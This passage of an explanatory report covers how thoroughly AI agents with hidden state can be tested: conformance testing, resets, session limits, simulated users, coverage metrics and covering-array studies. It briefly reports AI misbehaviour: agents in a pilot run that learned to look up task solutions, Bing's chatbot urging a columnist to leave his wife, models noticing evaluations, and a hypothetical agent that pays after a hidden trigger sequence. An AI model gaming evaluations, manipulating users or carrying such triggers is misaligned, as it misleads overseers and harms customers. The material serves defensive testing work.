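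Random variation between runs also makes it harder to tell whether the order had any effect. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) corrects for this when testing whether AI models' answers depend on the order of answer options, images or pieces of evidence. It presents the same material in six random orders, measures how often the answer changes, and subtracts how often it changes when the order stays the same. A tester of the refund agent can do the same, repeating one order as many times as there are different orders. The counts need to match because the chance of seeing at least one change rises with the number of runs.

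## What can tests guarantee when an agent has hidden state?

Covering arrays and sequence covering arrays are guaranteed to test for certain failures only if the tester has listed the events that cause them. A refund agent's behavior may also depend on something nobody listed, such as a note it saved last month. Since the 1950s, computer scientists have studied the general problem of how much tests can prove about a machine whose internal states the tester can't see.

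Tests alone prove nothing about histories that the tester hasn't run. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2025) explains that if the longest test has N inputs, a machine that responds correctly to the first N inputs will pass every test, even if it responds wrongly to a later one. A guarantee therefore needs an assumption about the hidden state, usually a limit on the number of states.

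### Testing a machine from the outside

A finite state machine has a fixed number of states, and each input makes it produce an output and move to a next state. In the simplest version, the current state and the input determine both the output and the next state. In *Conformance Testing*, Lee and Yannakakis describe how to check such a machine against a specification when only its inputs and outputs are visible. For every state and every input, the tester brings the machine to that state, applies the input, and then applies further inputs to identify the resulting state.

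The tester has to identify the final state, as a turnstile example in *Testing and Active Learning of Resettable Finite-State Machines* (Soucha, 2019) shows. A coin unlocks the turnstile, and a push on the bar lets one person through and locks it again. Extra coins should make no difference, but in a faulty version, a second coin locks the turnstile. Three tests (push; coin, coin; coin, push) try both inputs in both states, and the faulty turnstile passes them all because a coin never produces a visible response. The fault appears only when someone pushes the bar after the second coin.

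A push gives "locked" in one state and "free" in the other, so it identifies the state. Adding a push to the end of each test gives a complete set, with a reset before each test:

| Test | Correct responses | Next states that the test checks |
|---|---|---|
| push, push | locked, locked | A push on a locked turnstile leaves it locked |
| coin, push, push | none, free, locked | A coin unlocks it, and the next push locks it again |
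| coin, coin, push | none, none, free | A second coin leaves it unlocked |

The refund agent could have the same kind of fault. It might correctly refuse a customer who falsely claims a manager's approval, but save the note "manager approved" in its memory. The tester would discover the wrong state only by making another request.

### A limit on the number of states

A set of tests is m-complete if it detects every faulty machine with at most m states. The three turnstile tests are 2-complete. They miss a turnstile that stays unlocked after two coins but locks on the third, because this machine needs a third state to count the coins.

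To allow for one extra state, the tester tries every pair of inputs from each specified state instead of every single input, again followed by a push. This takes six tests:

- push, push, push
- push, coin, push
- coin, push, push, push
- coin, push, coin, push
- coin, coin, push, push
- coin, coin, coin, push

The last one catches the turnstile that locks on the third coin. Each additional state doubles the number of tests because the turnstile has two inputs.

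For a machine with k inputs and n specified states, the total length of an m-complete set of tests is at worst of the order

k^(m−n+1) · n³

according to Smetsers, Moerman and colleagues (2016), in *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing*. The exponent m − n + 1 is the number of inputs that the tester tries in every combination after reaching a known state. If the refund agent's ten events are the inputs, each extra state multiplies the work by ten. (This is a simplification, since the agent itself decides on approvals and refusals.) With 20 specified states and no extra ones, the formula gives 80,000 events, which an automated test might manage. With five extra states it gives 8 billion.

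Five extra states is a very small allowance. Vaandrager and Melse point out that each additional yes/no variable in a program can double its number of states. A hidden note on whether a customer is trustworthy could therefore turn 20 states into 40, for which the formula gives 8 × 10²⁴ events.

### The combination lock

Suppose the refund agent behaves correctly except after one specific sequence of six events, when it pays whoever is asking. Any wrong event sends it back to the start of the sequence. *Black Box Checking* (Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis, 1999) calls this kind of machine a combination lock.

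Each of the six events has ten possibilities, so there are 10⁶ candidate sequences. The formula gives the same number. If the correct agent needs only one state, the faulty one needs six to count the correct events seen so far, from zero to five, and 10^(6−1+1) · 1³ is a million. At one session per second, trying every sequence would take eleven and a half days. Testing random six-event sequences would take about three million sessions for a 95% chance of triggering the fault.

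No cleverer strategy avoids this, because an agent that has received five correct events responds exactly like one that has received none. If a tester leaves out any sequence, a lock with that combination passes every test. Peled and colleagues use this argument to prove that the number of steps needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of states.

Tests that cover every order of six events but allow other events in between don't help, because one wrong event resets the lock. Even a long run that contains every six-event sequence in consecutive steps may fail to open it. For example, a shorter lock might have the combination "claim, claim, tool error". If the customer makes three claims before the tool error, the last three events match the combination, but the third claim has already reset the lock to the start.

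Combination locks are an extreme case, which Peled and colleagues call "pathological". They also consider machines whose next states and outputs are chosen at random. For almost all of these, the number of steps needed to find an error, if there is one, grows only polynomially with the number of states. Any reachable state is usually only a few steps away, and the states can be told apart with short sequences.

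An AI agent is probably somewhere in between. A model that gives in after six events may already give in occasionally after five, and repeated tests could reveal this. But some situations are hard to reach by chance. Lee and Yannakakis warn that random inputs can leave a machine stuck in one group of states if few input sequences lead out of it. For the refund agent, a supervisor's message might arrive only after a refusal and then a request for an exception, and most random sessions would never get that far. Lee and Yannakakis describe a guided random walk, which records what it has tested and gives priority to what it hasn't.

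Smetsers and colleagues combined planned and random testing in a 2016 program-checking competition. Each test brought the program to a known state, added a random series of inputs (eleven on average), and ended with inputs that identify the state. They also ran a fuzzer, which repeatedly changes its inputs and keeps the changes that make the program execute new parts of its code. On the problems that involved finding error states, the fuzzer found more of them but missed some that the other method found. Testers can apply the first method to agents more easily than fuzzing, because a language model runs essentially the same code whatever the history contains, so code coverage gives a fuzzer little guidance.

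### Covering larger machines with the same tests

In 2025, Vaandrager and Melse proved that some established test sets detect faults in much larger machines than researchers had realized. They limited how many inputs it can take to reach a hidden state from a familiar one, rather than the number of states. Let A be a set of input sequences, usually one leading to each specified state. A test set is k-A-complete if it detects every faulty machine in which each state can be reached by a sequence from A followed by at most k more inputs, counting repeats. It must also detect every faulty machine, however large, in which two sequences from A lead to equivalent states.

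One example is a model of the FreeBSD operating system's TCP server, which handles network connections. The model has 55 states and 13 inputs. With k = 2, the guarantee covers machines with up to 9,309 states, whereas the older theory guaranteed only that the same tests would detect faulty machines with up to 57 states.

Some m-complete methods lack this property. For the turnstile, one such method produces five tests with 20 inputs in total, compared with 22 inputs for the six tests above. Both sets are 3-complete, but Vaandrager and Melse found a faulty five-state turnstile that passes all five tests and responds wrongly to "coin, push, coin, push", which is one of the six.

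The result doesn't make combination locks easier to open. An agent that has seen five correct events is five steps from the start, so k would have to be 5, and the tester would again need a million sequences. Detecting a failure that appears only after two hundred routine cases would require a far larger k.

Vaandrager and Melse do not settle how often faulty versions of real systems satisfy their assumption for small k. They cite experiments by Hübner and colleagues, who planted bugs in software for a train's speed monitor and an airbag controller. Tests from two m-complete methods found clearly more of the bugs than random tests did, even when the faulty program fell outside the theoretical guarantee. Such tests may therefore be useful for agents that don't meet the guarantee's conditions, but the tester couldn't call the tests complete.

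### Does an AI agent meet the conditions?

A fixed model that reads only its last L tokens (words or pieces of words) has a finite memory, so nothing that happened more than L tokens ago can affect its next action. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500,000 possible texts, each a different state. Even if each event takes up 500 tokens and the tester ignores differences in wording and distinguishes only ten kinds of event, the window holds 200 events, which can form 10^200 sequences.

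Most agents also remember more than the window holds. Each summary can pass a claim on to the next, so a customer's statement from the first hour may still affect the agent after a hundred summaries. Saved files and databases have no fixed limit that a tester could use for m. Outside information matters even for a simple chatbot. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes the company's AI search service, whose model receives recent conversation history, the user's message and the top web search results, which can change from one day to the next.

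Many of these states may lead to identical behavior. Peled and colleagues suggest estimating only the number of states that matter for the property the tester wants to check. If ordinary software blocks a second payment for the same order, that rule needs only two states per order, paid and unpaid, and a tester can check it thoroughly. If the rule depends on the model alone, nobody knows how many states matter. This is a good reason to enforce such rules in ordinary software where possible.

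Conformance testing also needs a complete specification. Soucha notes that even for conventional systems, specifications are often outdated, incomplete or missing. A refund policy specifies which refunds to pay, but not the correct reply to every message after every history. Peled and colleagues therefore check single properties, such as "no order is ever paid twice". Their method builds a provisional model of the system from its responses and searches that model for a violation. It then tries the violation on the real system, which either confirms the error or shows how to correct the model. This method doesn't need a full specification, but it still needs a limit on the number of states. Without that limit, a pass shows only that either the system is correct or both the system and its shortest failure are larger than the tests could cover.

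The machine must also stay the same during testing. A developer who updates the model or switches summarizers halfway through violates this condition.

Random variation between runs also makes testing harder, though testers can partly deal with it by repeating each sequence. Yannakakis (2006) notes in *Testing, Optimization, and Games* that if a machine moves at random and has a reliable reset, repeating a sequence will eventually reveal any wrong response it can produce. If the refund agent pays on only 20% of runs after the six-event combination, testers need to run each sequence 14 times for a 95% chance of detecting the error, which increases a million sessions to 14 million.

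*Complete FSM Testing Using Strong Separability* (Hierons and Mousavi, 2025) extends m-complete testing to noisy and random outputs. It shows that the usual methods can miss faults with such outputs because one measurement may fit two different states. For example, an observed approval rate of 92% could come from a state with a true rate of 90% or from one with a true rate of 95%. The extended method uses only inputs that separate the states more clearly. It still assumes that there are at most m states and that each input leads to a definite next state. The refund agent doesn't meet the second assumption, since a random decision to pay also changes the payment database.

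Engineers can rarely test ordinary software completely either. Lee and Yannakakis describe a network protocol with only 14 main states, but such systems also have variables, and typically have hundreds of thousands of combinations of state and variable values. They say a complete test is generally impossible for systems of this size, so engineers usually try each specified transition at least once.

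Testers can often read much of an agent's state directly. Lee and Yannakakis call an output that reveals the current state a status message. If the message is reliable, the tester only has to try every transition and read the message after each, without using extra inputs to identify the state. The refund agent's memory directory, context window and databases can serve this purpose. In the earlier example, the tester would see the false note "manager approved" immediately. Reading the state doesn't show how the model will react to it, but the tester can copy the whole session and try a different next event in each copy.

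### What resets hide

Resets make tests repeatable but limit what the tests can find. Hierons points out in *Using a Minimal Number of Resets when Testing from a Finite State Machine* that a reset splits one long test into shorter ones, which may miss faults that involve extra states. In Froger and colleagues' pilot run, for example, AI agents discovered how to look up the solutions only in sessions that continued from task to task.

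Hierons developed a method that joins tests with as few resets as possible. In one example, it fits eight tests of a four-state machine into two runs with one reset between them. The method needs a specification that gives the state after each test, so it would be hard to apply to a whole agent. A tester can still mix short and long sessions, for example by dividing 6,000 events equally between 300 sessions of ten events and ten sessions of 300. The short sessions try many different openings, but only the long ones can reveal a failure that needs forty earlier events.

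The tester should also check that the reset works. One way is to run the same short session many times after each of two very different sessions, with a reset in between. If the results differ between the two groups by more than chance would explain, something probably survived the reset.

### Limiting the length of sessions

A developer can limit the length of sessions instead of testing ever longer ones. If they fully reset the agent after every five events, a failure that takes six events to trigger can't occur. Five-event tests are then as long as any real session, so an agent can't pass by behaving well only until the tests end. With ten possible events, there are only 100,000 sequences of length five, and testing them all also tests the shorter sequences they begin with.

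Microsoft introduced such a limit in February 2023, soon after launching a chat version of its search engine, Bing. During a two-hour conversation, the chatbot tried to persuade *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose to leave his wife, Fortune (2023) reported. Microsoft said that problems tended to arise in sessions of 15 or more questions, according to GeekWire. It then limited users to five turns per session, each consisting of one question and one reply. Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge*, the blog post announcing the limit, that the software had to clear the context after each session so that the model "won't get confused".

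Before Microsoft released the new Bing preview, experts tried to provoke harmful behavior in many rounds of testing. But Microsoft wrote in a follow-up post, *The new Bing and Edge*, that its internal tests would not typically find "long and intricate chat sessions". It had released the preview to a limited group partly to discover unusual uses. Only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, but that would be about 10,000 in every million.

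Users asked for longer chats, and Microsoft raised Bing Chat's turn limit within days. Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023) and Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023) reported later increases.

| Date (2023) | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| February, first limit | 5 | 50 |
| A few days later | 6 | 60 |
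| Mid-March | 20 | 200 |
| June 1 | 30 | 300 |

The first limit was well below the 15 questions that Microsoft had associated with trouble, but the limits from March onward were above 15. Microsoft's posts don't include failure rates by session length, so we can't tell how much the limit helped or whether the model had become more reliable by the time Microsoft relaxed it. In September 2023, Microsoft's Mikhail Parakhin said that hardly anyone reached 30 turns and described the limit as mainly a way to slow down bots and remind users to start a new conversation (OnMSFT, 2023).

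Five turns is also a looser limit than five events. A user can paste several pages of text into one turn, so the number of possible histories is still enormous. And limiting the conversation's length doesn't clear saved memory or undo changes in the outside world.

An agent with a long task can't stop after five turns, but its developer can restrict what passes from one session to the next. Suppose the refund agent starts each session with an empty context window and no saved notes, and receives only a form with four yes/no fields, such as whether it has already refused a refund. The form can be filled in 16 ways. For each one, the tester restores the databases to a matching state and runs the 14 sessions that cover every three-event order, for a total of 224 sessions.

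## How can an open-ended history be turned into testable events?

Covering arrays and sequence covering arrays start from a list of events and values, but real histories have no such list. A customer can claim a manager's approval in thousands of ways. The tester has to decide which of them count as the same event, and every coverage percentage depends on such decisions.

### Choosing events, values and constraints

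The tester names the factors, lists their values and rules out impossible combinations before choosing a strength. *Effective Technical Reviews* (2024) recommends covering all pairs by default and adding the three-way combinations that the tester has particular reason to worry about.

Here is a model of three of the refund agent's events:

| Event | Values |
|---|---|
| Claim of authority | None; general ("a manager said it was fine"); with a reference number ("it's approval 4471") |
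| Tool error | None; the order system is down |
| History summarized | No; accurate summary; summary that records the claim as a fact |

The values form 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations. Two are impossible because a summary can't record a claim the customer never made, assuming summaries contain nothing made up. The remaining 16 contain 20 different pairs of values, and eight sessions are enough to cover all 20.

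Suppose the tester assumes that a claim's wording makes no difference. The tester merges the two kinds of claim into a single value, "yes", and has the customer say "a manager said it was fine" every time. That leaves ten possible combinations. The tester runs all ten, sees the agent pass, and truthfully reports 100% coverage of pairs and three-way combinations.

But when the order system is down, the agent accepts a false reference number as proof and pays. It normally catches a false number by looking it up in that system. None of the ten sessions included a reference number, so none triggered the failure. Measured against the original model, they cover only 15 of the 20 pairs (75%), and one of the five missing pairs is a reference number with a tool error. The eight sessions that cover all 20 pairs would have triggered the failure with two fewer runs.

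Varying the wording of the claims gives some protection against a bad grouping. If a random quarter of the claims had included a reference number, the three sessions with both a claim and a tool error would have had a 58% chance of triggering the failure at least once.

A tester can also check a grouping before relying on it. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) suggests measuring coverage by categories of meaning, such as the type of task and the style of language. To check whether a model treats equivalent wordings alike, it suggests giving the model 100 descriptions of the same programming function and expecting at least 95% correct results. The tester of the refund agent could do the same with 100 versions of the manager claim. But an agent that always fails on the same five wordings would also score 95%, so the tester should run each wording several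 times and look at the results for each one separately.

Some events are patterns across several messages, such as a claim followed by a tool error with no supervisor message in between. Elyasaf and colleagues let the tester describe each pattern as a small state machine that reads a session and accepts it if the pattern occurs. Coverage is the number of these machines that accept at least one test, and a search program looks for tests that raise this number.

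### Writing the history or steering toward it

The tester can't schedule the agent's replies or the contents of a summary, although both are part of the history. The tester can either write the earlier turns directly into the context window (prefilling) or run a live session and steer it toward the planned history.

A tester can produce every planned history by writing the earlier turns directly instead of running the agent through them. This also takes less computation, because testing step fifty requires one new action instead of fifty, although the model still has to read the whole history. The tester must set the databases and memory files to match, or the agent may find no record of a refund it supposedly paid.

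A model may behave differently when the history attributes replies to it that it didn't write. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recognize such text. They used questions on which each model had a stable preference, such as indie games or blockbusters. They inserted text that argued for the opposite choice, then asked the model for a final answer and whether it had written the earlier text. Claude Opus 4.5 identified the inserted text as foreign in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where it was inserted. It never identified its own text as foreign.

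The insertions affected behavior even when the model didn't identify them. When Wang and colleagues inserted a complete earlier reply, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference in 28% of cases while still saying that it had written the reply. Similarly, a refund agent could ignore a wrong approval that the tester wrote for it but follow one it wrote itself, which would make the agent look safer in the test than it is. However, Opus 4.5 might prefer indie games regardless of who wrote the earlier reply, so the 28% doesn't measure the effect of authorship alone.

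In a separate experiment with ordinary conversations, models asked to continue almost never commented on a replaced reply, so a lack of comment is poor evidence that the model took the history as its own. Small technical details can also reveal an insertion. One testing tool had added hidden tags to another model's messages when reloading them, and Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a clue. Models explicitly detected insertions less often when the inserted text imitated their own style.

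*TurnWise* (2026), a benchmark for multi-turn conversations, found that scores can change when a weaker model writes the earlier replies inserted into a test, although the ranking of the tested models usually stays the same. Inserted histories are therefore more reliable for comparing two agents than for measuring how often an agent fails.

In a live session, the agent writes its own replies, and another model usually plays the customer. It can be hard to get this simulated customer to follow the plan. Teja, Talur and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows*, measured how often it does. They wrote 500 plans for booking hotels, transport and other services, each with 11 to 38 steps. A plan might tell the customer to request a train at 7 a.m., try 8 a.m. if that fails, and ask for a taxi once every train has failed. The booking system's responses followed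 a script that the simulated customer couldn't see.

A plan counted as completed only if the customer made every request in the right order and with the right details. The table gives the percentage of completed plans when Qwen3 235B played the customer. In the last column, the model also kept a written record of what it had tried, what had happened and what to do next.

| Style of the assistant's replies | Plan only (%) | Plan and written record (%) |
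|---|---|---|
| Names the task that succeeded or failed | 62.8 | 96.0 |
| Says only "success" or "failure" | 72.6 | 93.2 |
| Lists every value tried so far | 82.0 | 90.6 |
| Repeats the latest attempt and suggests alternatives | 90.0 | 93.4 |
| Repeats the latest attempt | 92.8 | 94.2 |

Without a record of its own, the simulated customer relied on the assistant's replies to remember what it had already tried. An assistant that answers briefly could therefore receive a different test from one that answers in detail, even when the plan is the same. Most failures happened because the customer drifted from its goal. Longer plans failed more often with or without the record. The record didn't help every model, and Qwen3 32B completed fewer plans with it (16.8%) than without it (25.2%).

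These figures are a serious problem for covering arrays, which guarantee full coverage only if every session goes as planned. If each of the 14 sessions that cover all three-event orders had an independent 93.2% chance of following its plan, all 14 would do so 37% of the time. At 72.6%, the chance would be about 1%. The refund agent's sessions have fewer steps than most of these plans, but the agent's own decisions add uncertainty that the scripted booking system removed. The tester should calculate coverage from what happened in each session, not from the plan, and rerun sessions until the missing combinations appear.

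Other studies found fewer errors. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), reviewers judged 4 of 312 simulated replies incorrect. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) found that 4 of 194 conversations contained errors that could have made a correct agent fail. *BizAgentBench* (2026) found that the simulated customer broke the rules of the interaction in 4 of 50 tasks, and in none after its instructions specified the order of its actions. These studies used easier standards than Teja and colleagues did, since a reply can be reasonable without following an exact plan. Small error rates also accumulate over a session. If each reply has a 1.3% chance of being wrong, 12% of ten-reply sessions contain at least one wrong reply.

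A simulated user that departs from its script can also make the agent look better than it is. According to *ARGUS* (2026), 48.1% to 60.6% of the successes in tests with conventional simulated users came from conversations where the user broke its script. Some users revealed important information too early or gave in when the agent struggled. A method that kept the user closer to its script reduced this share to 33.6%.

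Live sessions with simulated customers aren't fully realistic either. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with real people. The agent caused 48.9% of the failures with simulated users. In the conversations with real people, the users caused 62.2% of the failures, often through ambiguity or misunderstanding. Simulated customers may be too precise to produce the confused histories that an agent encounters in practice.

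*Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) calls the need for live conversation in a benchmark "largely a question of cost". For agents, whether the conversation is live also affects which behavior the tester sees. A good compromise is to run the planned history live once, then copy the session and try a different next event in each copy. The agent wrote all the earlier replies itself, and twenty tests of step fifty take 69 actions (49 shared, plus one per test) instead of the 1,000 needed to run each test from the start. But all twenty tests share one history, so they can't replace sessions with different beginnings.

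Developers can also replace the model's replies with prewritten ones to test the rest of the agent. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, which researchers at BMW and Amazon's cloud business developed. They record each step of a session and automatically check that the rest of the agent responds correctly to the scripted replies. This makes it easy to test, for example, whether the software blocks a second payment, but not whether the model would have tried to make one.

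### What existing tools count

Several tools and studies from 2026 measure how thoroughly developers have tested an agent, but they count very different things.

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, scores five features of a set of tests: the tools the agent used, the paths it took, the states it reached, the extreme values it gave to its tools, and the language models on which the tester ran it. An agent can reach an unlimited number of states, so Bhardwaj first merges similar ones into abstract states. If the tests reach n different abstract states, the score is

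1 − e^(−n/λ)

where λ is the number of abstract states that the tester expects an agent of this type to have. With n = λ, the score is 1 − e⁻¹ ≈ 0.63. An agent with exactly 50 abstract states therefore scores 0.63 after the tests have reached every one of them. If the tester had set λ to 25, the same tests would score 0.86, and with λ = 200 they would score 0.22.

Bhardwaj suggests estimating λ from early test runs but acknowledges a "chicken-and-egg problem", because the tester has to test the agent to find out how much testing is enough. The score also depends on which states the tester merges. If λ and the merging rule stay fixed, the score can still show whether new tests reach new states, but the raw count n shows this just as well.

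Path coverage is the number of different paths the tests have revealed divided by the total number of paths, which the tester must estimate from the data. If the tests reveal d different paths, of which f₁ occurred once and f₂ occurred twice, the estimated total is d + f₁²/(2f₂). For 40 paths with f₁ = 20 and f₂ = 10, this gives 60 paths and a coverage of 67%. If another run then takes a new path, the estimate rises to about 63 and coverage falls to 65%, although the tester has seen more paths. The drop is reasonable because frequent new paths suggest that many remain undiscovered.

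Bhardwaj ran 7,605 trials with five models and three kinds of task, for a total of $227. The results include costs, response times and amounts of text, but no coverage scores, so they don't show how the scores behave on real agents. The trials also excluded agents that work for hundreds of steps.

In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) studied the harnesses of ten widely used open-source agents, including the general-purpose agent OpenClaw. An agent's harness is the ordinary software that runs its tools, manages its memory and decides what happens after each of the model's replies. Xiong and colleagues traced which parts of this code depend on the model's output and ran the developers' own tests. On average, the tests reached 44% of the lines in those parts.

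They then randomly sampled 700 decisions, or branches that depend on something the model produced. A decision was fully covered if the tests had tried every outcome. This was true of 25.6% of the decisions, while 49.9% never ran in any test. The results differed by the purpose of the decision:

| Purpose of the decision | Sampled | Fully covered | Never reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling the model's tool calls | 165 | 63 | 64 |
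| Orchestration (controlling the sequence of work) | 98 | 14 | 62 |

Xiong and colleagues suggest that tool calls are easier to test than orchestration because they have a fixed format, so a developer can write valid examples and vary them. Orchestration often depends on earlier interactions and accumulated state, which are harder to reproduce. If so, the code that depends most on history is also among the least tested.

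Good tools for building test histories seem to help. Kimi Code's developers wrote reusable helpers that imitate valid sequences of model replies and tool results, and its tests ran 93% of its model-dependent lines. But a test can run a line without checking that it works correctly. When Xiong and colleagues planted small faults in the model-dependent code of all ten agents, the existing tests caught only 33.6% of them on average.

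This measure leaves out the model's behavior and combinations of decisions. Two tests could exercise both outcomes of every decision in a small harness without covering every pair of outcomes. The refund agent's harness could have complete coverage even if the model accepted the claims of every customer who mentioned a manager.

Safety benchmarks test the model's behavior more directly, but it's hard to tell what they miss without a list of all unsafe behaviors. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by turning a benchmark into rules. For each unsafe case in the benchmark, a model wrote a specific rule that would have prevented it. Chen and colleagues kept a small set of rules that covered the benchmark and added them to the agent's instructions. Another model generated 500 new cases by listing plausible sequences of tool calls and inventing users who might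 request them. A new case counted as uncovered if the agent still acted unsafely with all the rules in place.

They applied this method to three benchmarks, using four environments from each, such as email, travel and finance. For an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, between 12.8% and 78.0% of the new cases were uncovered, depending on the environment. For the stronger GPT-5, which they tested in five environments, the range was 6.6% to 13.4%. In one uncovered case, a user asked the agent to answer an email about an invoice and use the payment link in that email. The agent answered the right email but took the link from another, forwarded email.

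These percentages are shares of the generated cases, not of all possible unsafe histories or of real use. They depend heavily on how the cases are generated. For GPT-4o-mini in the email environment of one benchmark, 56.4% of the new cases were uncovered when sequences of tool calls were listed first, but only 31.8% were when a model wrote unsafe cases directly. An agent might also break a rule that it has been given, which the method would wrongly report as a gap in the benchmark. The model that judged safety was right 91.5% of the time in an earlier evaluation, so judging errors could account for much of GPT-5's rate. Chen and colleagues don't claim that their cases are complete. The method is more useful for finding particular gaps, like the one with the payment link, than for estimating how large the gaps are.

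### Comparing tests with real use

An agent already in use produces another list for comparison, the histories that have actually occurred. NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (2021) recommends looking at combinations of inputs where code coverage doesn't apply, as with neural networks. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, had defined a measure for comparing two sets of data in this way. If L is the set of t-way combinations in the logs and T is the set in the tests, the share of logged combinations that nobody has tested is

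|L \ T| / |L|

where L \ T means the combinations that are in L but not in T. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) uses this formula to compare training data with test data. A result of 0 means that the tests include everything in the logs, and 1 means that they include none of it.

The ten sessions that missed the refund agent's fault covered 15 of the 20 possible pairs. If real sessions have contained 16 of the 20, including four of the five that the tests missed, the untested share of the logs is 4/16, or 25%. Three of the 15 tested pairs would then never have occurred in real use, so the untested pairs should probably be tested before those three get more runs.

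The tester should also count how often the untested combinations occur. If one session in 500 contains an untested pair and the agent handles 10,000 customer sessions a day, 20 sessions a day contain an untested pair. The tester can apply the same method to order by listing the three-event orderings in the logs and checking which ones no test has included.

The comparison requires labeling the logged conversations, and the labels can repeat the original mistake. If the tester labels every claim of authority "yes", the logs and the tests both appear to contain claims with tool errors, and the untested share comes out as 0%. The tester can catch this by reading a sample of the logged claims and looking for kinds of wording that no test has used. Finding a few claims that cite reference numbers would suggest splitting "yes" into two values.

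Logged histories can also serve as tests. Before releasing a model, OpenAI has it write the next reply to logged real conversations and checks those replies for misbehavior. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that models showed signs of recognizing an evaluation about as often in these tests as in real use, which was not true of traditional tests. OpenAI notes that this method is better for the range of problems likely in current use, while purpose-built tests are better for rare, severe problems.

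The tester of the refund agent can combine the two approaches by copying a logged session in which a customer gave a reference number, then making the order system fail at the next lookup.

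## Does combination coverage find failures in AI systems?

Covering arrays find failures in AI models. In the two most informative comparisons, both from 2026, they found about as many failures as random tests or somewhat more. They found clearly fewer than methods that used information about where earlier failures occurred. Both studies varied features of a single input, such as the blur in a picture or the slang in a question. No published study appears to have used covering arrays or sequence covering arrays to test agents over several turns.

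### Neurons as factors

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, and each neuron produces a number, its activation, for every input. *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) describes DeepCT, an early method from 2018 that treats the neurons in a layer as factors and looks for inputs that produce as many combinations of activations as possible. Testers don't have to list the relevant features of the input by hand.

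Later studies found that neuron coverage can rise without the tests finding more defects. This isn't very surprising, because a new pattern of activations needn't correspond to a new kind of behavior, and nobody has shown that a model's failures depend on only a few neurons. Raising neuron coverage also tends to produce unnatural inputs, according to Arif and colleagues. More recent work therefore mostly varies features people can recognize.

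### Covering arrays against other methods

In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) ran every combination in a small test space, so they could count exactly what a smaller set of tests would have missed. They gave four models 1,500 questions about pictures. They degraded the pictures in five ways, such as blur and noise, and altered the questions in five ways, such as typing errors and misread characters. Each type of change had four levels of severity, which gives 20 × 20 = 400 combinations per question, plus 40 single changes.

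In one case, Qwen2.5-VL still gave the correct answer, "black", when the picture was slightly blurred, and also when the question contained a few misread characters. With both changes together, it answered "brown".

Such failures were rare but affected many questions. Of the questions that Qwen2.5-VL answered correctly in their original form and after each change alone, 28.7% failed under at least one of the 400 combinations, although only about 0.5% of all answers to these questions were wrong. An affected question failed under about seven combinations on average. When Wan and Wang reran the two Qwen models' failures, about 90% recurred, so random variation explains few of them.

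Wan and Wang built the covering arrays from four factors: the type and level of picture change, and the type and level of text change. Covering all pairs of values takes 25 tests. The table gives the percentage of affected questions that each method found with 25 tests. The figures for covering arrays are averages over 64 arrays.

| How the 25 tests were chosen | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
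| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Covering array for pairs | 53% | 57% |
| Most severe changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Combinations that most often caused failures in three other models | 80% | 80% |

Even the best of the 64 arrays found fewer affected questions than testing the most severe changes first. The arrays' advantage over random tests may also be partly an artifact of how the experiment replaced skipped tests. When a mild change left a short question unchanged, the experiment skipped that test and used the next one in the array, or the most severe combinations once the array ran out.

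The arrays missed so much because most of these failures depended on all four factors. The "brown" answer required blur at level 1 in the picture and misread characters at level 2 in the text, and an array for pairs doesn't guarantee that these four values appear in the same test. But the number of factors in a failure depends on how the tester divides up the input. A tester could treat "blur at level 1" as one of 20 values of a single picture factor, and do the same for the text. The "brown" answer would then be a two-way failure instead of a four-way one, but covering all pairs would take all 400 tests.

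Testing only the most severe changes also misses failures. Among the questions that passed the single changes and the most severe version of all 25 pairs of change types, 14.1% failed under some milder combination for Qwen2.5-VL and 11.4% for Qwen3-VL. One reason is that a higher level of typing errors can change different letters instead of keeping the milder level's errors and adding more.

*STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on language model applications, using more factors and a higher strength. In the safety tests, eight features, including topic, politeness, slang and misspellings, described each harmful request. In the tests of two car navigation assistants, thirteen features gave more than 11 million combinations. A language model turned each set of feature values into a request.

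Sorokin and colleagues compared four-way sampling, random sampling and an evolutionary search. The evolutionary search starts with 20 random requests, keeps the ones that received the worst answers, then mixes and alters their features. For the safety tests, they also included ASTRAL, an older tool that covers combinations of features. Each method had two hours for the safety tests and three for navigation, and they repeated each run six times.

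The search found, on average, 2.5 times as many failures as the other methods. In the safety tests, the other three methods mostly performed similarly, so four-way sampling had no clear advantage over random sampling.

Counting failures favors the search, which can find many variants of one problem, while a covering array tries to include each combination at least once. But four-way sampling didn't find more kinds of failure than random sampling either. Sorokin and colleagues grouped similar failures and measured the share of these groups that each method reached. In ten comparisons, four-way and random sampling were never more than two percentage points apart. The search reached fewer groups than either of them on several weaker models, but slightly more on GPT-5-Chat.

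There may have been no difference partly because failures were so common. Even GPT-5-Chat, which failed least often, failed 27% of the search's safety tests. A covering array is most useful for finding a rare combination that random tests would probably miss. The grading was also imperfect. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers during the search and decided at the end which ones were failures, so the search may have favored requests that this model tends to grade wrongly.

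### Predicting larger combinations from smaller ones

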